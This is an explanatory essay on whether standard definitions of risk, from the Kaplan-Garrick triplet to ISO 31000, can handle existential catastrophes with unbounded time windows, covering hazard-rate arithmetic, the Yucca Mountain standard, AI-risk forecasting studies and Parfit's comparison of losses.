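# Applying Standard Definitions of Risk to Existential Catastrophes with No Time Limit

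## Standard definitions of risk and the meaning of existential risk

Risk analysis is the study of what can go wrong in an activity, how likely that is and how much harm would follow. The field is young. Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, put its age at 30 to 40 years, counting from its first journals and conferences. Engineers, regulators and physicians use it on nuclear reactors, offshore platforms, spacecraft heat shields and anaesthesia. These analyses usually cover a stated period, such as a year of operation or a single mission. In such cases, some of the parts have usually failed before, and someone can count the damage afterwards.

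An existential risk is the risk of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term, and *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists nuclear war, engineered pathogens, asteroid impacts and badly programmed superintelligence among the possible causes. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe, and its losses would have no end date. People who debate these risks still describe them as in ordinary risk analysis, using a probability and a loss, often multiplied together. Whether this approach still works depends on which standard definition of risk is used, because the definitions have different requirements.

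### The risk triplet and the risk curve

The nuclear industry has worked for decades with a definition from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who took a risk analysis to be the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer is a list. Each line holds a scenario sᵢ, its probability pᵢ and a measure of its damage xᵢ. Together these form a risk triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

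R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A hypothetical chemical plant shows how the list works. In any year, the plant can have at most one of three accidents.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Deaths | Probability of at least this many deaths | Probability × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic leak | 0.05 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.1 |
| Fire | 0.01 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.1 |
| Explosion | 0.001 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

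The first three columns are the triplets. To get the fourth, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities from the bottom: 0.001 for 500 deaths or more, 0.001 + 0.01 for ten or more, and so on. Plotted against the number of deaths, these sums form a descending staircase. Kaplan and Garrick smooth the staircase into a line, which they call the risk curve, because they treat each "scenario" as a category (a "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes). For any level of damage, the curve gives the probability of suffering at least that much.

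The best-known risk curves come from the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accidents at American nuclear plants. On logarithmic axes, these curves bend down between two limits. Kaplan and Garrick interpret one limit as the probability of any damage and the other as the "maximum possible damage". The second limit is easy to accept for a reactor, because only so many people live within reach of the fallout. It is much less clear whether or where the curve ends for an existential catastrophe.

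The scheme accommodates unprecedented events better than it first appears to. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had objected that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so every analysis leaves some out. Kaplan and Garrick responded by adding a line to the list, numbered N + 1, for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. The analyst assigns this line a probability like any other, using the fact that no such scenario has occurred so far as evidence.

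Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish "frequency", the outcome of repeated trials, from "probability", a degree of belief. They calibrate probability with a lottery. Someone who is exactly as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000 gives that event a probability of 0.632. The event need not be repeatable, and no statistics on it are needed. Risk therefore depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have denied that reaching inside was risky, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

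They also wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept", and added that a single curve is not big enough either. An analyst rarely knows how often pipes break, so the fuller version of the definition replaces the single pᵢ with a probability distribution over possible frequencies. This produces a family of curves, one for each level of confidence. For example, the analyst is 90% confident that the true frequency is no higher than the 90% curve shows.

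### Expected loss

The single number they meant is the expected loss, the average of all possible losses, each weighted by its probability. For the chemical plant, the expected loss is 0.7 deaths a year, the sum of the last column.

A second invented plant has only one accident scenario, a 35% chance each year of a leak that kills two people. Its expected loss is 0.35 × 2, again 0.7 deaths a year, but its risk curve is very different. The chance of at least two deaths is 0.35 at the second plant and 0.061 at the first, while the chance of at least ten is zero at the second and 0.011 at the first, so the two curves cross. The second plant kills two people about every three years, whereas the first has no deaths in most years but kills 500 people about once in a thousand years. A reasonable person could prefer either plant, and expected loss doesn't distinguish between them.

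Kaplan and Garrick therefore rejected defining risk as probability times consequence and preferred "probability and consequence". They argued that two designs can carry clearly different risks without either risk being bigger. An analyst can still rank them by assigning a utility to each level of damage and averaging, but only "at the cost of a great loss of information". Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls expected value a "simple but insufficient" definition, because a risk-averse decision maker puts more weight on the extremes than an average does. Aven goes further and would drop some current perspectives on risk because they misguide decision makers. His best example is the use of expected loss as a general concept of risk.

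Expected loss remains one measure of risk among several. The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis (2018), the field's professional body, includes expected deaths in a year and expected deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. It adds that expected consequences can be informative "for large populations and individual risk, but not otherwise". The restriction makes sense. An insurer with a million drivers pays out close to the average every year, so the average works as a forecast. For an event that can happen only once, the average will not match any actual outcome. Existential catastrophes are the extreme case of such events, yet much of the argument for preventing them relies on expected loss.

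### The definitions in the standards

The international standards do not require anyone to calculate risk by multiplying probability by severity. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually cited as Guide 51, is written for people who draft safety standards for products and systems. It defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity ...", and leaves open how to combine them. It defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment, which is adequate for a guide about products such as helmets and electrical appliances. But people who are never born have no health to injure, so on a literal reading, an assessment of human extinction under Guide 51 would include the deaths but leave out the missing generations.

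ISO's *Risk management* (2018), numbered ISO 31000, has a wider scope and defines risk more abstractly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad. The standard lets users determine likelihood "objectively or subjectively, qualitatively or quantitatively", so it permits a subjective probability of extinction. The definition is difficult to apply to humanity because it depends on objectives. ISO wrote the standard for organizations, whose management can state what they are trying to achieve. Humanity has no such body, and people disagree about what its objectives are or whether it has any. ISO is preparing a third edition of *Risk management*, and the comment period on the committee draft had ended by March 2026.

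A Society for Risk Analysis committee led by Aven concluded from earlier failures that the field would never agree on one definition. It instead listed seven that express much the same idea, among them "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" and "the consequences of the activity and associated uncertainties". The word "activity" is broad enough to include natural phenomena. Logan, Aven and colleagues, in *The role of time in risk and risk analysis*, give "life on earth" as an example of an activity. The consequences matter "with respect to something that humans value", which can include a long future as well as property. Of the standard definitions, the one based on consequences and uncertainties covers existential catastrophe most easily.

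### The risk concept and the risk description

The glossary also separates definitions of risk from measures of risk, and much of the later argument depends on this distinction. The definitions give the risk concept, which is what it means to face a risk, while the measures belong to the risk description, which expresses how large the risk is.

The concept is written (C, U), where C is all the consequences of the activity and U is the uncertainty about what they will be. Logan and colleagues warn that this is not a formula for multiplying C by U. The notation records only that risk has these two sides. Aven's example is an offshore oil installation, where gas leaks and blowouts may occur and may hurt or kill the people on board. Nobody knows today which of these events will happen or what their effects will be, so we can say that the crew faces risk without using any numbers.

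The description of risk is (C′, Q, K). C′ is the set of consequences the analyst has chosen to look at, such as the number of deaths on the installation. It is a selection from C and may leave out much of it. Q is a measure of the uncertainty about C′, usually a probability, though it can also be an interval of probabilities or a verbal grade. K is the background knowledge behind C′ and Q, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. Logan and colleagues add to both the concept and the description an event window, the period in which an event must occur to be counted, and a consequence window for its effects.

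K, the knowledge behind a probability, is important but easy to overlook. One analyst might use the records of ten thousand similar valves to estimate a 1% chance that a valve will fail next year, while another relies on a hunch to estimate a 1% chance that a new technology will end civilization. The probability, Q, is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only Q will treat the two estimates as equally solid. Aven recommends reporting the strength of the knowledge alongside the probability, using criteria such as the amount of relevant data, the agreement among experts and how well anyone understands the phenomena.

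Kaplan and Garrick held that the completed table of triplets "is the risk". The Society for Risk Analysis instead lists the triplet as a metric, alongside expected loss, and comments that "none of these examples can be viewed as risk itself". The difference matters when a measurement fails. If the risk is the table, an analyst who cannot fill in the table has no risk to report, although Kaplan and Garrick would reply that a degree of belief is always available to fill it. If the risk is (C, U), it exists whether or not anyone has found a good way to describe it. On this second definition, a critic who argues that nobody can quantify the chance of human extinction is objecting to a description of the risk, and humanity may still face the risk even if the critic is right. Similarly, a precise estimate of C′, such as deaths among people now alive, can be sound and still miss most of what someone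 fears in C.

The concept (C, U) cannot rank risks, because nearly every activity has uncertain consequences for something that people value. It applies to a picnic as much as to a nuclear war. Any claim that existential risks are large, or larger than others, must therefore come from a description of the risk.

### What makes a risk existential

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect), intensity (how badly) and probability. Car theft is personal and endurable, thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal, meaning that it annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom defined them as risks whose bad outcome would wipe out all intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

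Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the structure of the earlier definition but changed the wording. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with "premature extinction" or with the permanent and drastic loss of its "potential for desirable future development". He divided such risks into four classes based on technological maturity, a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Humanity might die out before reaching maturity, survive without ever reaching it, reach it in a dismally flawed form, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them.

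The philosopher Toby Ord gives a shorter definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). An existential risk is one that threatens such destruction. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, explains the loss of potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures": a world without humans, a world without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia.

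As in the rattlesnake story, risk under these definitions depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Later physics showed that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk because there was some subjective probability of disaster at the time. His treatment of probability is therefore close to Kaplan and Garrick's, and the difficulties come from the words that describe the consequence.

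A catastrophe that humanity survives is existential only if its damage is permanent. Bostrom's example of a disaster that falls short is a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade, which would be horrible but endurable because humanity could eventually recover. An observer in the fifth year could not distinguish it from a regime that never ends, and no finite period of observation can establish that a surviving civilization will never recover. Permanence is even harder to establish in Bostrom's subclass "recurrent collapse", where civilization falls and recovers in an endless cycle, because each collapse is temporary and only the pattern is permanent.

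"Potential" causes a different problem. An accident investigator counts what an accident destroyed, but Bostrom writes that finding the loss in an existential catastrophe requires asking how much value would have come to exist without it. The answer depends on assumptions about the future that nobody will be able to check after the catastrophe. If a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, the potential is at least 10¹⁶ lives. If humanity's descendants could settle space and run minds on computers, Bostrom's lower bound rises to the equivalent of 10⁵² lives. These estimates differ by 36 orders of magnitude, a range that would make it hard to plot damage on the horizontal axis of a risk curve, as a reactor analyst does. It is also not settled that potential is the right thing to measure. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, weighs it against definitions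 in terms of lost expected value.

Neither Bostrom nor Ord uses "humanity" to mean just the human species. Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think that the biological category matches what people have reason to value. Ord, as Convergence Analysis quotes him, does not intend the word to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or successors to *Homo sapiens*. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford, went further in a passage that *Existential risk*, by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, reproduces. It said that if humans merged with intelligent machines or replaced themselves with them, that would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, although it might be one if the new beings had far worse lives. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about such a future, including how many humans had died and how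 many were still alive, and disagree about whether an existential catastrophe had happened.

Even the meaning of extinction is somewhat unclear. Bostrom considers the possibility of another intelligent species evolving on Earth after humans die out, and he still counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe. But he says "humanity" means Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include such a species. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and an analyst would have to choose between them to know exactly which event to assign a probability to.

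Once the analyst has settled these matters and written "human extinction" in the scenario column of a table like the chemical plant's, the other columns still have to be filled in. The plant's probabilities were for one year. Must a statement about extinction also have a time limit, either for the event, for its consequences or for both? The plant's losses were numbers such as 2 and 500. Must the loss from extinction also have an upper bound for a risk curve or an expected loss to mean anything? Anyone can enter a degree of belief in the probability column, but can anyone know the probability of an event that has never happened?

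## Whether a risk statement needs a time limit

Risk analysis developed around losses with clear limits, such as a house fire or a lost ship. In *The need for a new narrative*, Hanger-Kopp and Handmer doubt that its methods carry over to threats without such limits. They mainly criticize the ISO 31000 standard. Analysts who apply it, they write, generally treat uncertainty as a probability and concentrate on known, largely quantifiable risks "clearly bounded in space and time". Existential threats have no such boundaries, and even experts dispute their basic features. Hanger-Kopp and Handmer consider several remedies, including a separate standard for global risks, more trust in qualitative and narrative methods, and, most radically, no longer using the word "risk" for these threats.

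Hanger-Kopp and Handmer's evidence is mostly about how people use the standards. ISO's definition of risk contains no time limit, and they concede that it applies more widely than it first appears to, because it refers to objectives. But people do add time limits in practice. Their example is the World Economic Forum, whose 2020 report on global risks counted only events that could do harm within the next ten years. Under that rule, an engineered pandemic in 2090 would not count as a global risk until 2080. An analyst could drop the rule and keep the rest of the method, so the objection about time succeeds only if a risk statement is meaningless without a time limit.

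### The event window and the consequence window

Logan and colleagues wrote against a related belief, that risk analysis can deal only with the immediate consequences of an event. They blame the belief on a failure to separate two lengths of time. The event window, τ, limits which events count, and the consequence window, η, limits how long after each event its consequences count. If α is the activity, ατ is the activity observed from now until time τ. Both windows then become subscripts on the concept and the description of risk:

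Risk = (C, U)_ατ,η

Risk description = (C′, Q, K)_ατ,η

Neither the event window, τ, nor the consequence window, η, has to be a fixed number of years. For one person's health, τ can be the rest of that person's life, which nobody knows in advance. For a process plant, τ can be a period T or the time until the first major accident, Tₑ, whichever is shorter, so τ = min{T, Tₑ}. Suppose an analyst observes a town for ten years and a flood comes at the end of the ninth. If η is five years, the analyst counts flood deaths until the end of year fourteen. If η is the rest of the event window, the count stops at the end of year ten.

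Logan and colleagues end their list of possibilities by remarking that "both τ and η could be infinite". They do not develop this remark, and every window in their worked examples ends, though sometimes at an unknown time. They therefore show that the concept of risk allows unlimited windows, but not that anyone can describe a risk over them.

Their main example is Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in 2017. One month after the storm, the island had 534 excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number in previous years. After six months it had 1,654. Falling trees and floods killed some people directly, but damage to infrastructure and water supplies went on killing for months. (Estimates of the toll differ, and Logan and colleagues set the dispute aside to keep the example simple.)

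They then plot the expected deaths from similar hurricanes in the Caribbean over event windows of up to ten years. Expected deaths rise with τ, the length of the event window, because a storm is more likely in a longer window. They also rise with η, the period over which deaths are counted, because a longer count includes more deaths per storm. If the chance of one such storm is p, the expected loss is 534p on the one-month count and 1,654p on the six-month count. The second is about three times the first whatever p is, so better data on storm frequency would not remove the difference. The choice of η can also affect policy, because a sea wall saves lives on the day of the storm, whereas backup generators for hospitals save them over the following months, and a one-month count would undervalue the generators. Logan and colleagues warn that changing the horizon may reverse the ranking of two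 measures.

A probability is ambiguous if its time window is missing. Logan and colleagues discuss a curve relating silica dust exposure to lung cancer, on which half the population develops the disease after 22 days of exposure. The curve doesn't show whether they develop it within a year or within a lifetime. In their own hypothetical version, 14 days of exposure to a toxin leads to a 25% chance of cancer within one year, 30% within five years and 95% within ten. A P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similar catastrophe, is similarly ambiguous if it has no date, except that the missing window is τ.

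The standard definitions of risk do little to prevent people from leaving out the time period. In *Explicit and implicit inclusion of time in the definitions of risk*, Selvik and Abrahamsen (2020) found that none of the current definitions, including those in international standards, mentions time explicitly. The definition of reliability does, because it refers to failure-free performance over a given interval. An engineer therefore has to specify a period when stating a pump's reliability, but not when stating its risk. Selvik and Abrahamsen conclude that it is not enough to treat time as an implicit part of the consequences. Kaplan and Garrick's risk triplet does not mention time explicitly either. The chemical plant's table had "in a year" in a column heading, but the triplet's three questions did not require it.

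For an existential catastrophe, a limit on the event window, τ, does not impose one on the consequence window, η. Bostrom and Ord both require the damage to be permanent, so η has no end, but τ can be as short as the analyst likes. "The chance of human extinction by 2100" is a coherent phrase with an event window of less than a century and an unlimited consequence window. An analyst who uses it ignores catastrophes that begin after 2100, but not the people who would have lived after 2100 if an earlier catastrophe had not happened. How to value their absence is a separate problem. The phrase "bounded in time" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to either window.

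### Yucca Mountain

The United States has tried to regulate a danger that lasts longer than the periods risk statements usually cover. Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the burial site for the country's spent nuclear fuel. Written history covers about 5,000 years, while the planned waste includes neptunium-237, which has a half-life of more than two million years, and iodine-129, which has a half-life of seventeen million years.

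Logan and colleagues use Ho's early assessment of the site, from 1992, as an example. Ho estimated the probability that a volcanic eruption would disrupt the repository within 10,000 years. The consequence is a yes or no because Ho did not assess how a disrupted repository would affect people. Such a long event window was manageable partly because the analysis included so little detail about the loss.

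The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also chose 10,000 years when it issued a safety standard for the site in 2001. *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit appeals ruling that later struck down the 10,000-year limit, describes the standard. The Department of Energy had to show a "reasonable expectation" that, for 10,000 years, a hypothetical person living near the site would receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the waste. For later periods, the department had to calculate and publish the highest dose, but no limit applied.

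EPA stopped at 10,000 years partly because it doubted that computer models could give reliable projections over hundreds of thousands of years. It already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste, as did many repository programmes abroad. A shorter period also put more weight on the design of the repository, which people can control. But EPA did not argue that the danger would be over by then. The National Academy of Sciences, whose advice Congress had told EPA to obtain, expected the highest doses tens to hundreds of thousands of years after burial, or later. It found "no scientific basis" for a limit of 10,000 years "or any other value". It recommended assessing the repository at the time of greatest risk, as long as that fell within the period of stable geology, which it put at about a million years.

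The disagreement shows how an event window can make a project look safer than it is. Metal canisters hold the waste at first and fail much later, so a test that ends while most of them are intact mainly measures their early performance. The Academy complained that the 10,000-year limit "makes compliance rather easy".

Nevada and several environmental groups sued, and in July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the limit on narrow grounds. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 required a standard "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings, and EPA had adopted a period that the Academy had expressly rejected. The judges did not hold that a risk assessment must always run to the time of peak risk. They wrote that "this might be a very different case" if EPA had started from the Academy's recommendation and then adjusted it for policy reasons, and they left EPA free to ask Congress for permission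 to depart from the advice.

EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the limit of 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then until a million years after disposal. The second limit is about a third of the average American's yearly dose from natural sources. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the federal government had never before tried to regulate public health so far into the future.

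Some members of the public had asked for an even longer period, perhaps ten million years. EPA replied that nobody can know how long the geology will remain stable, and that an open-ended standard could lead to "possibly endless debate" over when the highest dose would occur. The officials deciding on a licence needed a definite point at which they could say that the repository had passed or failed. Britain's official guidelines, by contrast, set a risk target of undefined duration, but the country's radiological protection board called the scientific basis for risk calculations beyond a million years "highly questionable". The British target suggests that a regulation can have an unlimited event window, although the evidence for calculating the risk eventually runs out.

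Evidence about Yucca Mountain can support projections so far ahead because rocks change slowly. The Academy was much less confident about people, and said that we can extrapolate human activity only decades ahead or "at most, a few hundreds of years". EPA avoided such predictions in its 2001 rule by requiring the Department of Energy to hold society, human biology, knowledge and technology constant. The projected dose is therefore for someone who lives like a resident of today's Amargosa Valley, but in the geological conditions of the distant future.

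An analyst could also hold technology and society constant when estimating the risk of asteroid impacts, because orbits set the rate at which large objects arrive. This fails for engineered pathogens, nuclear war and AI. Technology and society determine how dangerous those are, so holding them constant would mean assuming the answer. The million-year standard is good evidence that regulators can work with a very long event window when a slow physical process drives the hazard, but it offers little support for a million-year estimate of the chance that humanity destroys itself.

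Under the rule, EPA let the Department of Energy leave out events with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in 10,000 years, which EPA converts to 1 in 100 million per year. When EPA proposed extending the standard to a million years, it proposed keeping this annual cut-off. An event at the cut-off has a 0.01% chance of occurring in 10,000 years but about a 1% chance in a million.

### Hazard rates and cumulative probability

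The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe in a period, given survival up to its start. The condition matters because humanity can go extinct only once. If the hazard rate is h every year, the chance of surviving one year is 1 − h, and the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. The chance of a catastrophe at some point in those n years is therefore

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If the hazard is a constant 0.1% a year, the probability of catastrophe is about 1% over a decade, 9.5% over a century, 63% over a millennium and 99.995% over 10,000 years. It approaches 100% as the period grows. Adding up the annual figures is accurate enough for a decade but gives 100% for a millennium, because it counts the full 0.1% even for years that humanity might not survive to reach.

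The same annual hazard can therefore sound negligible or overwhelming, depending on the event window. A speaker can truthfully quote the probability over a millennium to alarm an audience, or the probability over a year to reassure it.

If a risk statement has no time limit, a constant hazard of any size makes catastrophe certain, so the probability is useless for comparing policies. Suppose a treaty cuts the hazard from 0.1% to 0.05% a year. The probability of catastrophe over all time stays at 100%, even though the average time until catastrophe doubles from 1,000 years to 2,000 and the probability of catastrophe within a century falls from 9.5% to 4.9%.

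The hazard may fall over time if humanity passes through a dangerous period and then becomes safer. Suppose it is 10% this century, 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after that, and so on. The chance of catastrophe is then 14.5% after two centuries and 16.6% after three, but it rises only to about 19% over all time. Humanity therefore has roughly an 81% chance of never suffering the catastrophe.

It would be natural to conclude that humanity has a chance as long as the hazard keeps falling towards zero, but that is wrong. If h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on are the hazards in successive periods, the chance of surviving forever is the infinite product

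(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

This product is greater than zero exactly when every hazard is below 100% and the sum h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + … is finite. Since 1 − h is never larger than e⁻ʰ, the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so it is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, only finitely many hazards can be one half or more. For all the others, 1 − h is at least e⁻²ʰ, so their part of the product stays above zero.

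The halving hazard meets the condition because 10% + 5% + 2.5% + … adds up to 20%. A hazard of 10% divided by the number of the century (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on) does not meet it, because the hazard falls towards zero so slowly that its sum grows without limit. The table compares four hypothetical hazards that all start at 10% in the first century. The last one halves each century until it would drop below 0.01%, then stays at 0.01%.

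| Event window | Constant 10% | Halves each century | 10% ÷ number of the century | Halves, with a floor of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 centuries | 65.1% | 18.7% | 26.0% | 18.7% |
| 1,000 centuries | Over 99.9% | 18.7% | 53.1% | 26.4% |
| 1 million centuries | Over 99.9% | 18.7% | 76.5% | Over 99.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 18.7% | 100% | 100% |

The second and fourth hazards have the same cumulative probability for the first thousand years, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. Over unlimited time, however, the probability of catastrophe is 18.7% without the floor and 100% with it, although with the floor it passes 50% only after about 490,000 years. The probability over unlimited time therefore depends on whether a tiny hazard persists indefinitely, which no observation made in the first thousand years could settle. The expected value of an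 unlimited future is sensitive to the same assumption.

An unlimited event window also makes the word "extinction" too broad. If humanity is bound to end one day, the probability of extinction is 100% whether we die out this century or flourish for a billion years first. Bostrom avoids this by writing "premature extinction", which acts as a time limit based on what humanity could still have achieved rather than on a date. In Logan and colleagues' terms, τ would last as long as humanity still has potential to lose, much as it can last for the rest of a person's life. Doctors know roughly how long people live, but nobody has a comparable figure for humanity's potential. For Bostrom, the window doesn't end at technological maturity either, since a mature civilization can still ruin its prospects.

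The concept of risk therefore allows an event window with no end, but a risk description that uses one is nearly useless unless the analyst is willing to defend a view about how the hazard will behave forever. With an end date, the analyst needs a view only up to that date, though even this is a lot to ask for a technology such as AI.

### Forecasts for 2100 and for the next thousand years

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project in which people who disagreed about the danger from AI tried to find out why. The sceptical group had nine "superforecasters" (generalists skilled at forecasting) and two experts on the subject. The concerned group had 11 experts, whom the project found through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and on video calls,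 and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse qualified if it began before 2100 and then kept the world's population below one million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million consecutive years. So the event window closed in 2100, and the consequence window for a collapse was a million years, which stood in for "permanent". The million-year window made the question precise, though no one alive today could check whether a collapse lasted that long.

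The two groups began far apart and hardly moved. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The median concerned participant went from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the disagreement probably didn't persist because of a lack of engagement.

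The groups' forecasts were much closer on another question, about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. The medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. This question changed the outcome as well as the time horizon. Severe harm included extinction, a fall of half in the human population, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. If the population stayed large but average well-being was below 4 for a thousand years, that would count as severe harm but not as an existential catastrophe under the study's definition. The sceptics' 30% is therefore not their estimate of the chance of extinction over that period. The published medians are not enough to tell how much of the convergence came from the longer horizon and how much from the different outcome. They therefore don't establish that the groups agree AI is very dangerous in the long run and disagree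 only about timing.

Suppose each group's forecast for 2100 reflected a constant annual hazard from 2023 onwards. Extending the window to a thousand years would then raise the concerned group's probability of existential catastrophe from 20% to about 94%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 1.5%. The gap between them would widen from about 20 percentage points to more than 90. A longer horizon brings such forecasts together only if the groups expect the hazard to change over time in different ways.

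Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group concentrated its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly across the thousand years. If the sceptics had spread their 30 percentage points perfectly evenly, only two or three would have fallen before 2100. Widening the list of harms while keeping the 2100 deadline would then have left most of the disagreement in place.

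Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (median 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). The sceptics based their later timing on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned reasoned from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, and expected humanity to be in danger as soon as AI became much more capable than people. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers fell on either side of the 2100 deadline, at 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

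## Defining the loss when the damage is permanent

The consequences of an existential catastrophe never end, so an analyst measuring the damage must decide in advance what to count, and that decision can reverse the ranking of two disasters. A loss is a difference between two futures, so the analyst must choose a future to compare with and a standard for judging which is better. The analyst must also decide whether to judge the loss by what eventually happens or by what people could expect at the time, and how large a loss must be to count as existential.

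### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the 99% war and extinction was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

Suppose eight billion people are alive, the survivors of the 99% war eventually rebuild, and humanity would otherwise have Bostrom's minimum of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. The table ignores births lost during the recovery.

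| Change | Additional deaths | Additional future lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| From peace to a war that kills 99% | 7.92 billion | None |
| From a war that kills 99% to a war that kills everyone | 80 million | 10¹⁶ |

If only deaths count, going from peace to the 99% war is 99 times as bad as going from the 99% war to extinction. If future lives count as well, the second step is more than a million times as bad as the first. The second step is worse as long as the survivors would have had more than 7.84 billion descendants, which is far fewer than 10¹⁶ and fewer than the number of people alive today.

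Parfit argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. He thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness. People who care little about the sum of happiness but value science, the arts and progress towards a just world would regret the lost achievements of future centuries. The two groups would rank the outcomes in the same way but count different things as the damage.

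In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public to make Parfit's comparison, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. Among 213 British participants who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best, only 23% thought the difference between the 80% catastrophe and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe. The figure was 50% in a separate group asked to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% in a group told that survivors would go on to a very long future, better than today in every way. The American figures were lower (19%, 39% and 67%) but followed the same pattern. Most people therefore seem to judge by the number of deaths unless they are prompted to think about the future. The 77% figure is weaker support for Parfit than it looks, because those participants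 did not have to judge whether such a future was likely.

Parfit's ranking also depends on whether the survivors recover. Torres (2015) points out in *A New Typology of Risks* that a permanent, repressive world government could prevent worthwhile future lives as effectively as extinction. The difference between peace and such a regime might then be as great as the difference between the 99% war and extinction, even if the takeover killed hardly anyone.

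### Four definitions of the loss

Greaves surveys four ways to define an existential catastrophe. The narrowest is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. To apply it, an analyst must know whether any such life survives, including successor species and settlers on other planets, and whether the extinction was premature.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under a definition that counts only extinction, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although the takeover did most of the damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord still recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it is accurate, because everyone understands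 it.

A broader definition covers any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, as judged after the event. Greaves measures that value by comparing the future with immediate, painless extinction. The lost fraction can exceed 100%, since a future full of suffering could be worse than no future. To apply this definition, an analyst would have to know how the rest of history turns out and how it would have gone without the event.

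This definition gives an odd result for trivial actions. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road, and the small delay changes which people are later born, which leads a century later to a permanent totalitarian takeover. By the definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks this is strange but perhaps harmless, because nobody could have foreseen the takeover, and not helping was just as likely to lead to disaster. Counting only harm that is part of the event itself, such as the deaths in a tsunami, would avoid this result, but it would also exclude the cases the definition is meant for, because most of the harm from extinction or a permanent dictatorship comes in the centuries that follow.

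Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead call an event existential if it destroys a large fraction of expected value, which is calculated like expected loss but averages the value of possible futures. They support this definition with the example of a regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. If the regime's arrival does not count as an existential catastrophe, a definition based on permanent loss leaves out something we should try just as hard to avoid. If it does count and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent.

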